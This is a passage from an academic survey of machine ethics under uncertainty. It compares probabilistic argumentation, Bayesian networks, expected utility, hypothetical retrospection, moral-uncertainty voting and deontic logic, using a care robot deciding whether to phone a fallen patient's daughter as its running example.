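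In *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2025) prove that this problem is general. A framework with uncertain arguments can match every set of completions that ASPIC+ with uncertain rules or premises can produce, but only if it includes dependencies. A designer would therefore do better to mark facts and rules as uncertain and let a program work out which arguments disappear together. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) considers uncertain preferences, which make the defeats uncertain rather than the arguments. The robot, for example, would not know whether d2 outranks d3, which is a moral doubt rather than a factual one.

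*Control frameworks*, which Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis introduced in 2018, also include arguments that the agent can choose whether to use. *Modelling Control Arguments via Cooperation Logic in Unforeseen Scenarios* (2022) describes them as having a fixed part, an uncertain part and a control part. Suppose the robot can send for a night nurse. Doing so would give it an argument that undercuts A: help is coming, so d2 does not apply. B would then survive in both completions, and the robot could respect the patient's request whether or not the sensor works.

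If the nurse might be off sick, the robot can no longer guarantee this. *Possible Controllability of Control Argumentation Frameworks* (Mailly, 2020) studies a weaker condition, which requires only that some choice by the agent succeeds in at least one completion. That might be enough for a negotiator seeking any chance of agreement, but success in one completion is a poor reason for the robot to leave a patient on the floor.

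### A sensor that may be faulty

Completions do not come with any indication of how likely they are. The *constellations approach* adds this by giving each possible graph a probability. Polberg and Hunter recommend it for an agent that is unsure which arguments another agent knows about, but it also suits the sensor. Suppose the sensor is faulty with probability 0.2, so that C is present with probability 0.2. The probability that the robot accepts an argument is the total probability of the graphs in which that argument survives:

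$$P(X \text{ accepted}) = \sum_{G \,:\, X \in \text{grounded}(G)} P(G).$$

A, the argument for calling, survives only in the graph without C, so the robot accepts it with probability 0.8. The robot accepts B, the argument for not calling, with probability 0.2.

The logic does not determine whether 0.8 is enough to act on. That depends on how much worse a missed fall is than a needless call, and the graph does not represent this difference.

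With several uncertain arguments, a designer needs a probability for every combination. The usual shortcut is to give each argument and attack its own probability and assume that they are independent, as *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (2024) does for most of its results. Suppose a pressure mat by the patient's bed has also given an alarm, and it too is faulty with probability 0.2. If the faults are independent, at least one argument for calling survives with probability 0.96. If both devices run off the same power supply and always fail together, that probability is 0.8, the same as with one device.

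The number of graphs also grows quickly, and 20 uncertain arguments give over a million. The same work reduces the computation for some graphs with tree decompositions, which break a graph into small overlapping pieces.

### How strongly to believe an argument

The *epistemic approach* works with a single graph and gives each argument a degree of belief. Anthony Hunter and Matthias Thimm proposed conditions that these degrees might satisfy. One is *coherence*, which requires that if $X$ attacks $Y$, then $P(X) \le 1 - P(Y)$. If we count only the attacks that succeed, and the robot believes C to degree 0.2, coherence limits its belief in A to at most 0.8 but would also allow 0.1. Another condition requires belief in any attacked argument to be at least 1 minus the total belief in its attackers. Together the two conditions fix A at 0.8 and B at 0.2.

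Those are the same numbers as before, but the designer had to choose the right conditions to get them. Another of Hunter and Thimm's conditions requires full belief in any argument that nothing attacks. Nothing attacks C, so under this condition the robot would have to believe C fully instead of to degree 0.2.

The two approaches represent different kinds of uncertainty, and *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) points out that an agent can have both at once. Suppose the daughter says, "Don't ring me tonight, it's Tuesday." She may mean that she works on Tuesdays or that a nurse visits then. The robot can be unsure which argument she has in mind and, separately, unsure whether the nurse will come.

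The probability of an argument is less clear. Prakken (2018) observes in *Probabilistic Strength of Arguments with Structure* that probabilities belong to statements and events, and that an argument is generally neither. Prakken takes an argument's strength to be the probability that all its premises and conclusions are true. If each step depends only on the premises it uses, this probability is the product of the strengths of the rules. Two steps of strength 0.7 give 0.49, so an argument can be more likely than not to contain a falsehood even if nobody has an objection to it.

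This works for d1, because one can ask how often an alarm means a fall. It does not obviously work for d2, because it is hard to say what it would mean for a fall to create a duty with probability 0.7, unless the number expresses moral uncertainty.

Prakken shows that the more probable of two conflicting arguments should not always win. Suppose 90% of people who live in Denmark speak Danish, but 75% of English-speaking academics who live there do not. The argument that a particular English-speaking academic in Denmark speaks Danish has strength 0.9, and the argument against has strength 0.75. The weaker argument should win because it is based on the more specific group. The stronger one depends on the unstated assumption that being an English-speaking academic makes no difference, which the 75% figure shows to be false.

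Specificity cannot help with Nixon. Knowing what share of Quakers and what share of Republicans are pacifists does not tell anyone what share of Republican Quakers are. Prakken therefore thinks it just as rational to leave both arguments standing as to prefer the one with the higher number. (The analysis covers only arguments with conflicting conclusions, and leaves undercutters like C for later work.)

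### The probability of a duty

Riveret, Oren and Sartor (2020), in *A Probabilistic Deontic Argumentation Framework*, calculate the probability that something is obligatory. In their example, vehicles may not enter a park unless there is an emergency. There may or may not be a vehicle at the gate, and the sensors may indicate an emergency, indicate no emergency, or leave the matter undecided. Riveret and colleagues treat the six combinations as equally likely.

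The prohibition takes effect only if there is a vehicle and no emergency, so its probability is 1/6. Given that there is a vehicle, the probability is 1/3 that it is prohibited from entering, 1/3 that it is permitted to enter, and 1/3 that the question is undecided. Subtracting the probability of the prohibition from 1 therefore does not give the probability of a permission.

A further, contrary-to-duty obligation requires a driver who enters in breach of the prohibition to stop driving. For a vehicle that has entered, this obligation holds with probability 1/3. On the same approach, the care robot has a duty to call with probability 0.8 and a duty not to call with probability 0.2. If it calls, the probability that it has broken a duty and owes the patient an apology is 0.2. Ross would have expected some amends even in the cases where the robot had a duty to call.

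Riveret and colleagues take the probabilities as given and do not address how to choose an action. Their results could help a park decide where to send wardens, but someone would still have to decide how high a probability justifies sending one.

### Weights and an inconsistency budget

Some argumentation methods give each argument a score between 0 and 1 that measures how acceptable it is, rather than how probable. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) belongs to this line of work, in which each argument or assumption starts with a base score that its attackers lower and its supporters raise. A simple rule is to multiply the base score by 1 minus the attacker's final score. If A and B start at 1 and C at 0.2, A ends at 0.8 and B at 0.2. These figures again match the probabilities, but they do not imply that 80% of such alarms are genuine.

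Weights can also go on attacks. The user then sets an *inconsistency budget*, which is the total weight of attacks that the user is willing to ignore. Baldi and colleagues illustrate this with three arguments in a circle, where *a* attacks *b* with weight 2, *b* attacks *c* with weight 1, and *c* attacks *a* with weight 4. There is no stable extension unless somebody ignores an attack:

| Ignored attack | Cost | Stable extension |
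|---|---|---|
| *b* on *c* | 1 | {*b*, *c*} |
| *a* on *b* | 2 | {*a*, *b*} |
| *c* on *a* | 4 | {*a*, *c*} |

Baldi and colleagues make a mistake in their derivation. With a budget of 3, they ignore both of the lighter attacks and report {*a*, *b*} as the result. But once the attack of *b* on *c* is ignored, nothing in that set attacks *c*, so the set is not stable. Ignoring both attacks gives {*b*, *c*}, which a budget of 1 already allows.

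Their main proposal combines such budgets with assumption-based argumentation. It gives weights to facts but not to ethical principles, because they do not want to decide in advance which principle matters more. It works like this:

1. The designer gives each relevant fact a weight.
2. The program works out the weight of each attack from the facts in the attacking argument.
3. It looks for sets of principles that can stand together if it ignores some attacks within the budget.
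4. It lists these sets with their costs, and a person chooses.

They implemented this in clingo, a solver for answer set programs, and made two choices that affect the results. An attack has the weight of the lightest fact behind it, and the penalty for ignoring several attacks is the weight of the heaviest, not the sum. Ignoring ten attacks of weight 7 therefore carries the same penalty as ignoring one.

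In their example, a care robot's patient refuses her medicine. Beneficence is a reason to give it to her, and respect for autonomy is a reason not to. The weights come from a fuzzy system like the one Dyoub and Lisi (2025) describe in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making*. Such a system turns ratings, such as 9 out of 10 for the severity of an illness, into degrees of "high" or "low", applies rules written by experts, and turns the result back into a number. Here the risk of physical harm gets 0.7 and the patient's reluctance 0.9, which become 7 and 9 because clingo works with whole numbers. The 0.7 measures how high the risk is on the experts' scale, not the probability of harm.

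With a budget of 0, there are two stable extensions. One contains beneficence and supports giving the medicine, and the other contains autonomy and supports not giving it. With a budget of 7 (or 14 if costs were summed), there is also a third, which contains both principles and supports both actions. The robot can't do both, so this extension is useless as advice, but the budget it needs indicates how serious the conflict is. Baldi and colleagues also note that giving the medicine has weight 7 and not giving it has weight 9, so the program's result slightly favours respecting the refusal, and a person may overrule it.

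That recommendation brings back the weighing of principles that they wanted to avoid. Comparing 7 with 9 gives the two principles equal weight, because it assumes that a point of medical risk matters exactly as much as a point of reluctance. It also favours patients who refuse forcefully. If the same patient had said no quietly and received a 6, the program would have favoured giving her the medicine, even though she had still refused it. The list of extensions and costs seems more useful than the recommendation, because it leaves the comparison to a person who can see what the numbers stand for.

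### Whether a Bayesian network does the job better

A *Bayesian network* is a graph of variables, such as whether the patient has fallen and whether the alarm has sounded. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. Many statisticians would use a Bayesian network for the bed sensor instead of argumentation. In *Explaining Legal Bayesian Networks Using Support Graphs*, Timmer, Meyer and colleagues concede that it is difficult to build probabilities into argumentation, whereas Bayesian networks already include them.

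The sensor shows how serious this objection is. Suppose the patient falls on one night in 100, and a working sensor sounds on exactly the nights when she falls. A faulty one sounds on half of all nights at random. As before, the sensor is faulty with probability 0.2. In 10,000 nights, one would expect:

| Sensor | Nights | Alarms | Alarms with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| working | 8,000 | 80 | 80 |
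| faulty | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| total | 10,000 | 1,080 | 90 |

When the alarm sounds, the probability that she has fallen is therefore 90 out of 1,080, or about 8%. The argument graph gave 0.8 for the argument that starts from the same alarm. The results differ because falls are rare and faulty sensors sound often, so the alarm is strong evidence that the sensor is faulty. If 0.2 had been the probability of a fault after taking the alarm into account, the network would have given 80.2%, and the two methods would nearly agree. The graph gives a sensible answer only if whoever supplied the 0.2 had already done the Bayesian calculation.

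Defenders of argumentation can reply that a Bayesian network does not represent rules or exceptions explicitly. It can allow for a faulty sensor, but only through entries in a probability table. Each new yes-or-no condition that affects the alarm, such as a visitor sitting on the bed, doubles the number of rows in that table, so ten conditions need 1,024 rows. Engineers have ways to reduce this number, but in an argumentation system the designer just adds a rule. Prakken describes an argument as a partial Bayesian network with some of its tables incomplete. Someone can argue from the claim that an alarm usually means a fall without saying how often the patient falls when there is no alarm.

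The reply is convincing about the effort of building a model and about explaining it. In *Inference and Attack in Bayesian Networks*, Timmer, Meyer and colleagues doubt that judges and lawyers can easily understand a network, and think that arguments are closer to the way they reason. But the reply does not justify the 0.8, because a badly wrong estimate is a bad basis for a decision even when it is clearly explained, and the frequency of falls is still relevant when it is left out.

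The two methods can also be used together. Timmer and colleagues have derived arguments from forensic networks to explain the networks. *Supporting Discussions About Forensic Bayesian Networks Using Argumentation* (Wieten, Bex and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that uses arguments to record experts' reasons for and against their choices in building a network, and to resolve their disagreements as far as possible. The method is based on an actual dispute between two forensic experts. Such disputes matter because the accuracy of a network's answer depends on the probabilities in its tables. If the faulty sensor sounded on one night in 100 instead of one in two, the probability of a fall after an alarm would rise from 8% to about 80%.

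The care robot could reasonably use a network to estimate how likely it is that the patient has fallen, and arguments to reason about its duties. Evidence and duties then don't have to be measured on the same scale. But d2 would have to change, because it applies only if she has fallen, and even an 8% chance that she is lying on the floor may well be reason enough to call.

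## When the outcomes are uncertain

If the alarm means only an 8% chance that the patient has fallen, the care robot can make a call that is probably needless, or stay silent and perhaps leave her on the floor.

### Expected utility and its critics

The standard method in decision theory is to choose the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

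$$EU(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\, u(x).$$

Suppose a designer values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | She has fallen (0.08) | She has not (0.92) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| call | −10 | −5 | −5.4 |
| do not call | −100 | 0 | −8 |

The robot should therefore call. With these values, it should call whenever the chance of a fall is above about 5%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk gives two cases in which the method seems too rigid. Some people would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, because they especially want to prevent disasters. If every death counts the same, expected utility forbids this, since the first option results in 0.001 deaths on average and the second in 0.0005. Some people would also rather expose a hundred people to a 1% risk of death each than expose one person to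 a 90% risk. Expected utility forbids that too, because it means 1 expected death instead of 0.9.

Both cases depend on simply adding up deaths. A defender of expected utility could treat a disaster as worse than the sum of its deaths, or count unfairness as a bad outcome in its own right. The entry replies that taking a risk matters morally apart from any outcome. For example, dropping a brick from a high building without looking is wrong even if the street turns out to be empty.

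The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, adds that companies seldom defend an accident by saying it resulted from a policy that was best on average. Instead, they admit they should have done more, or they blame somebody else. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company may believe its policy was best on average but be afraid to say so.

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) gives a harder case. A hospital robot has enough power to revive the patient in front of it, but not to get back to its charging station afterwards. If other patients will probably need reviving later, the robot may maximize expected utility by leaving this one to die and going to recharge. Baum and colleagues accept that ethicists disagree about this choice, but argue that nobody would trust a robot that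 left the patient. They conclude that machines need explicit moral principles as well as utilities.

Hansson considers it unworkable to add a principle banning any action that might wrong somebody. Anyone who drives a car slightly raises the risk of death for everybody else in town, so a ban on all such risks would make social life impossible. A designer could forbid only risks above some threshold, but any threshold is hard to justify. As the philosopher Robert Nozick observed, a tradition that treats stealing even a penny as a violation of rights has no minimum for the amount of harm, so it cannot easily have one for the probability of harm. Setting the threshold according to the benefits of the risky action would bring back the weighing of consequences that the ban was supposed to prevent.

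### Looking back from each possible future

People often talk each other out of bad decisions by saying they will regret them later. Hansson extends this to cases where the future could go several ways. Each possible course of events after a choice is a *branch*. The agent imagines looking back from a later point in a branch and asks whether the choice was morally acceptable. If any actions are acceptable from every branch they might lead to, the agent should choose one of them.

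Hansson asks what a person should have done, given what they knew and valued when they decided. Regret is the wrong test, because people can regret a decision over things they could not have known when they made it. Someone who turns down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms, although refusing was sensible at the time.

An agent in one branch can appeal to outcomes in the others. Suppose a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building, and there is never a fire. The owner can defend the expense by pointing to the branches in which the alarm would have saved lives. If there is a fire, the owner may wish the building had sprinklers, but can still say that a fire was unlikely and that sprinklers would have used up money needed for other investments.

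Nobody can examine every branch, so Hansson recommends looking for the ones in which each option would be hardest to defend. For the care robot, these are the branch where it calls and the patient is fine, and the branch where it doesn't call and she has fallen. In the first, an 8% chance of a serious fall was enough to justify a telephone call. In the second, the only defence is that she had asked for privacy and a fall was unlikely, and few daughters would accept that.

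Sometimes every option has a branch in which it is indefensible. Hansson then writes $f(a,v)$ for how badly action $a$ violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint $v$, and recommends the action whose worst violation is least bad:

$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that minimizes } \max_{v} f(a,v).$$

The value of $f$ already accounts for what the agent knew about the probabilities, so an unlikely disaster does not automatically outweigh everything else. But Hansson gives no method for calculating $f$, so people who use this framework for moral argument have to supply the judgments themselves.

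Hansson still accepts expected utility for some decisions. If compulsory seat belts would reduce a country's road deaths from 400 a year to 300, and the aim is to reduce deaths, the average outcome is a very good guide, because random variation evens out over so many accidents. It is a worse guide to a one-off decision.

Hansson argues that looking back on a decision from an imagined future makes moral reflection more serious and concrete, even though the judgment uses only present knowledge and values. This is plausible for a risk manager who has to imagine explaining an accident to the victims' families. A computer program doesn't benefit from imagining the future vividly, so an automated version of the method needs some other advantage.

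### From branches to arguments

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turn the procedure into an algorithm. The designer lists the available actions, the branches that each might lead to and their probabilities. The program then works as follows:

1. For every branch, it builds an argument that the action was acceptable, even though it led there.
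2. It compares each pair of branches that belong to different actions, under each moral theory that the designer has chosen.
3. One branch's argument attacks another's if the answer to two critical questions is yes. Did the other branch turn out worse, according to the theory? And did the other action also have worse prospects beforehand?
4. It adds up the probabilities of each action's unattacked branches. This total is the action's *acceptability*, and the program chooses the action with the most.

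The second critical question represents Hansson's requirement to judge a decision by what the agent knew. For a utilitarian theory, a branch attacks one with lower utility if the attacking branch's action had at least as high an expected utility. (The paper's prose states the first utilitarian question backwards, but its algorithms are correct.) For a ban, a branch that respects the ban attacks one that breaks it if the action in the attacked branch was more likely to break the ban.

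Their main example is a university library system. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the system can see that all the other students have borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book, which means using their data without permission, or ignore what it knows. If it recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it. The student passes with probability 0.7 after using the book and 0.3 otherwise, so a recommendation gives a chance of

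$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54,$$

compared with 0.30 without one. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out.

Kolker and colleagues try several sets of values, always counting a pass as worth 1:

| What else matters | Expected utility: recommend | Expected utility: ignore | Acceptability: recommend | Acceptability: ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.54 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 |
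| discovery costs 1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 |
| discovery costs 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.513 | 1 |
| a ban on misusing data | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the first row, the branch where the student fails without help has no defence, because a recommendation might have led to a pass and had better prospects. That branch has probability 0.7 (the paper once misprints it as 0.3), so ignoring the book has an acceptability of 0.3. The same objection does not apply when a student fails despite a recommendation, because ignoring the book would have had worse prospects.

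When the penalty for discovery is 5, the prospects are almost equal, but ignoring the book is now slightly better and the attacks change direction. The only recommending branches that survive are those where the student passes and nobody finds out, with a total probability of 0.54 × 0.95 = 0.513. A difference of 0.01 in expected utility therefore produces a large gap in acceptability, so the size of the gap does not measure how close the decision was.

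With only a utilitarian theory and ordinary utilities, the method always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. No argument can attack that action, since the attacker's action would need prospects at least as good. Every other action has a branch that is worse than some branch of the best action, so it loses some acceptability. The algorithm would therefore make the same choices as expected utility in the cases about disasters and fairness. It would also explain each choice as a short exchange, in which the student complains that the library could have done better and the library answers that the alternative had a lower expected utility.

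Kolker and colleagues depart from ordinary expected utility in two ways. The first is to sort utilities into classes, where anything in a higher class outweighs any amount of anything in a lower one. In an example from Hansson, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If holidays are in the higher class, there is no need to decide how many apples a holiday is worth, because no number is enough. But even a one-in-a-billion chance of the holiday would then beat a lifetime's supply of apples, which Kolker and colleagues acknowledge is a problem.

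The other departure is to use several moral theories at once, as in the last row of the table. Every recommendation breaks the ban, so all its branches are attacked and its acceptability is 0. Ignoring the book has one attacked branch, where the student fails, but it wins with an acceptability of 0.3. The algorithm as printed does not produce this 0.3, because it records no attack between two branches when the theories differ on which is worse. It would give ignoring the book an acceptability of 1, which leads to the same verdict.

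### Plans with several steps

Many decisions lead to further decisions, so *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to whole plans, which specify what to do in each situation at each time. A plan can unfold in several ways, called *histories*, and each history now gets an argument in favour of the plan. The designer can also rank the moral theories, with ties allowed. An attack on a plan does not count if a higher-ranked theory favours that plan.

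They illustrate this with Hal, the diabetic who might take Carla's insulin. Hal's next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 0.4 chance of surviving each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals Carla's insulin, the possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| both live | 0.6 | 0 |
| only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
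| both die | 0.1 | −20 |

The expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. Hal should steal if utilitarianism ranks above an absolute ban on stealing, and wait if the ban ranks higher.

If the two theories rank equally, the program chooses the plan with the least *non-acceptability*, the probability of ending up in a history that is open to attack. Waiting scores 0.84, because every history in which Hal dies is open to attack under the utilitarian theory. Stealing scores 1, because every history that follows from it is open to attack under the ban. The program therefore chooses waiting, although Hal will then very probably die.

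Their formula does not quite match this definition, since it multiplies each history's probability by the number of attacks on it. Stealing then scores 3 only because the example divides waiting into three histories: Hal dies in the first hour, dies in the second, or survives. A plan should not look worse because a designer divided the alternatives more finely, so the plain probability seems the better measure.

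The program first searches for plans where any alternative that does better on one consideration does worse on another. It then compares the arguments for these plans. The designer can also set a budget for ordinary costs, so that a machine investing a company's money does not bankrupt the company by giving to charity.

Kolker and colleagues tested the program on a longer version of the case. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying and Carla a 0.1 chance in every ten-minute step without insulin. Hal may be arrested on the way to her house, and he can leave money for what he takes. One theory considers only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's.

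| Theories | Plan | Non-acceptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal | steal | 0.109 | 52 ms |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | wait | 0 | 53 ms |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | steal | 0 | 66 ms |
| Hal's, Carla's and a ban on stealing, equal | steal | 0.237 | 70 ms |
| Hal's and a ban on stealing without paying, both above Carla's | steal and leave a lot of money | 0.147 | 77 ms |

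The paper suggests that the 0.109 in the first row arises because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway. But under the paper's rules, the theory about Hal's welfare cannot attack the chosen plan, because that plan has the best prospects for him. The figure must instead come from the risk to Carla, which would explain why it drops to 0 when Hal's welfare outranks hers.

Hal steals in the fourth row, although an equally ranked ban made him wait in the two-hour version. Here the ban adds only 0.128 to the non-acceptability of stealing, which is the chance that Hal survives two steps and avoids arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). Apparently, he is usually dead or under arrest before he can take anything. In the two-hour version, stealing is immediate and always breaks the ban. The ban therefore has less influence when Hal's attempt to steal is likely to fail, which is a strange reason to find an attempted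 theft acceptable.

Kolker and colleagues measured the running times on a laptop, using a problem with only 286 combinations of situation and time. The number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so they recommend the current algorithm for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

### Small wrongs and grave ones

Unlike the systems based on Dung's semantics, this method does not use reinstatement. In the library case with the ban, every argument that attacks "ignore the book" supports a recommendation, and the ban defeats all of those arguments. In Dung's theory, "ignore the book" would therefore recover and have an acceptability of 1 instead of 0.3. The lower figure has some merit, because the student who failed had a real reason to want help, and like the duties in Ross's theory, that reason does not disappear when another is stronger. But the program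 only counts attacks, so a scoring rule could replace its arguments without changing any verdict.

A more serious fault is that every successful attack counts the same, whether it concerns a death or a minor breach of the rules. Suppose the designer forbids the care robot to call when the patient has asked for privacy, and ranks this rule equal to her welfare. Calling always breaks the rule, so its acceptability is 0. Staying silent can be attacked only if she has fallen, so its acceptability is 0.92 when the chance of a fall is 8% and 0.01 when the chance is 99%. The robot therefore stays silent in both cases.

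The algorithm introduces this fault. Hansson's own fallback rule compares how bad the violations are, and leaving someone on the floor when she has almost certainly fallen is much worse than an unwelcome telephone call, so the robot should call. The algorithm replaces the degree of violation with a probability, which is easier to compute but omits severity, the most important consideration here. Ranking the patient's welfare above her privacy also gives the right answer in this case, but then, as in value-based frameworks, even a tiny gain in welfare would outweigh her privacy.

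### Voting among moral theories

A more direct way to combine moral theories is to add up their scores. Each theory $t$ gives an action $a$ a score $t(a)$, and the designer has a degree of confidence in the theory, called its *credence* $c(t)$. The agent then chooses the action with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*:

$$\sum_t c(t)\, t(a).$$

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the credences should depend on the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a stock of scarce insulin in another. A country-wide blockade makes the insulin valuable, but the robot has no time to work out how long the blockade will last. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce utilitarianism's credence for the insulin room (from 0.6 to 0.2 in one version) but leave it at 0.6 for the patient's room.

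The adjustment doesn't change the choice in that example. Utilitarianism gives the insulin a score of 1 and the patient 0, while the rule-based theory gives them 0 and 3. The adjustment lowers the overall score for saving the insulin from 0.6 to 0.2, but saving the patient scores 1.2 both before and after. The adjustment also seems to confuse two kinds of uncertainty. Doubts about the blockade are a reason to distrust the robot's estimate of how many lives the insulin will save, but not obviously a reason to doubt that saving lives is what matters.

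Using different credences for different actions can even overrule a unanimous verdict. Szabo and Modgil give an example in which two theories both favour the insulin, with scores of 1 against 0 and 4 against 3, but the robot saves the patient:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{insulin: } & 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2.2 \\
\text{patient: } & 0.13 \times 0 + 0.87 \times 3 = 2.61
\end{aligned}$$

They defend the result as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. The defence is not convincing, because the result depends on where each theory's scale starts. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores doesn't change its preferences, but the insulin then wins by 1 to 0.

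Even with fixed credences, the sum is meaningful only if the theories use a common unit. Otherwise, one theory could dominate the sum just because its values are measured in units a million times smaller. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, doubt that utilitarianism and duty-based theories have a common unit. They propose voting instead, with each theory's influence proportional to its credence, and test two voting methods on simple computer versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards somebody else.

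In *Nash voting*, each theory has a budget of votes, and the program learns to cast them to that theory's greatest advantage. In a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always wins, no matter how many people are on the track. When the agent could do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or push a large man in front of it, the program essentially never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley, even when the credences were almost equal.

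*Variance voting* rescales each theory's scores so that they are equally spread out, then adds them up. This method responds to the number of people at risk and finds the compromise. But Ecoffet and Lehman show that adding an option that neither theory favors can change the result. They add a button that would harm a huge number of people, with a score of −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the theory based on duties. Suppose there are five people on the track and one on the other, and the scores are rescaled within this single decision. Adding the button raises the credence in utilitarianism needed for the program to divert the trolley from just over half to about 89%, because rescaling then makes the difference between one victim and five tiny on the utilitarian scale.

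The method of Kolker and colleagues needs no common unit, since each theory compares the branches separately. It also respects unanimity: if every theory gives one action better prospects than all the others, nothing can attack it. But unwanted options can change its verdicts too. Suppose the care robot needs someone to fetch medicine at night and has a rule against waking the patient:

| Option | Utility | Chance of waking her | Acceptability without the courier | Acceptability with the courier |
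|---|---|---|---|---|
| phone the daughter | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| text a neighbour | 9 (probability 0.6) or 11 (0.4) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| send for a courier | 10.5 | 0.9 | – | 0.1 |

When the robot can only phone the daughter or text the neighbour, it phones the daughter. If a courier is also available, the courier's higher utility attacks both branches of phoning the daughter, so the robot no longer phones her. It also rejects the courier, who would probably wake the patient, and texts the neighbour instead.

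Some fault of this kind may be unavoidable. Ecoffet and Lehman cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which implies that a voting method that doesn't use chance can both respect unanimity and ignore irrelevant options only if a single theory always decides. The 2025 version allows a designer to rank all the theories in a strict order. A designer who does this accepts that condition, because the highest theory then decides everything except ties.

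## Comparison with deontic logic

The care robot's rules contain the word "ought", but ASPIC+ gives it no meaning. "Ought to call" and "ought not to call" are just two labels that the designer has declared to conflict. Deontic logic instead defines "ought" and works out what follows from the definition. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* to the subject dates it as an academic discipline from a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright.

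### Ideal worlds

*Standard deontic logic* adds an operator $O$ to classical logic. $Op$, "it ought to be that $p$", is true if $p$ is true in every ideal world, meaning every possible world where things are as they should be. The logic assumes that there is at least one such world. Two principles follow:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{K:}\quad & O(p \to q) \to (Op \to Oq) \\
\text{D:}\quad & \neg(Op \wedge O\neg p)
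\end{aligned}
$$

K holds because whenever $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" are both true in every ideal world, $q$ is too. D holds because no world contains both $p$ and its negation, so obligations cannot conflict.

The definition distinguishes between having no duty to call ($\neg O\,\text{call}$) and having a duty not to call ($O\neg\text{call}$), but the robot's rules do not. If the robot has neither a duty to call nor a duty not to call, it is free to choose.

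Suppose the patient has fallen and has also asked for privacy. If d2 and d3 are written as conditionals without exceptions, d2 gives $O\,\text{call}$ and d3 gives $O\neg\text{call}$. Together these contradict D, and every statement follows from a contradiction.

Some philosophers would give up D because they believe in genuine moral dilemmas. This removes the contradiction, but if the robot ought to call and ought not to, there are no ideal worlds, so every sentence is trivially true in all of them. It follows that the robot ought to set fire to the house and also ought not to. Someone can believe in dilemmas without believing that a single dilemma makes everything both obligatory and forbidden.

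### Chisholm's puzzle

Roderick Chisholm, who also devised the example of the red light, found in 1963 that the logic fails even where there is no dilemma. Suppose there has been no alarm and the patient has asked for privacy, but the robot calls her daughter anyway. In the morning it reports to the patient. Writing $c$ for "the robot calls" and $s$ for "the robot says that it called", four sentences all seem true:

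1. The robot ought not to call: $O\neg c$.
2. It ought to be that if it does not call, it does not say that it called: $O(\neg c \to \neg s)$.
3. If it calls, it ought to say so: $c \to Os$.
4. It calls: $c$.

Sentences 1 and 2 give $O\neg s$ by K, and sentences 3 and 4 give $Os$. D rules out having both, so the four sentences are inconsistent, even though the robot should clearly own up now. Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, since it applies only if the robot has broken the duty in sentence 1.

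The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* considers the obvious alternative translations. Each makes one of the four sentences follow from another, although in English none follows from the others. If sentence 2 becomes $\neg c \to O\neg s$, it follows from sentence 4, because a classical "if" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. If sentence 3 becomes $O(c \to s)$, it follows from sentence 1 for a similar reason, and so does "it ought to be that if the robot calls, it burns the house down".

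Changing only sentence 2 has another bad result. The robot ought not to call, and it ought to say that it called, so by the rules of the logic it ought to do both, which means it ought to lie. Philosophers call this kind of result the *pragmatic oddity*.

### Ranking the worlds that are not ideal

The trouble is that standard deontic logic considers only ideal worlds, and once the robot has called, the actual world is not one of them. *Dyadic* deontic logic ranks all the worlds from better to worse and makes obligations conditional. $O(q/p)$, "if $p$, it ought to be that $q$", is true if $q$ is true in all the best worlds where $p$ is true. A ranking that fits Chisholm's sentences is:

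| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| the robot does not call and does not say that it did | best |
| it calls and says so | second |
| it calls and does not say so | worst |
| it does not call and says that it did | worst |

In the best world overall, the robot does not call. In the best world where it does not call, it does not say that it called, and in the best world where it calls, it says that it did. The three obligations are therefore consistent with each other and with the fact that the robot calls. None of them follows from the others, and nothing obliges the robot to lie.

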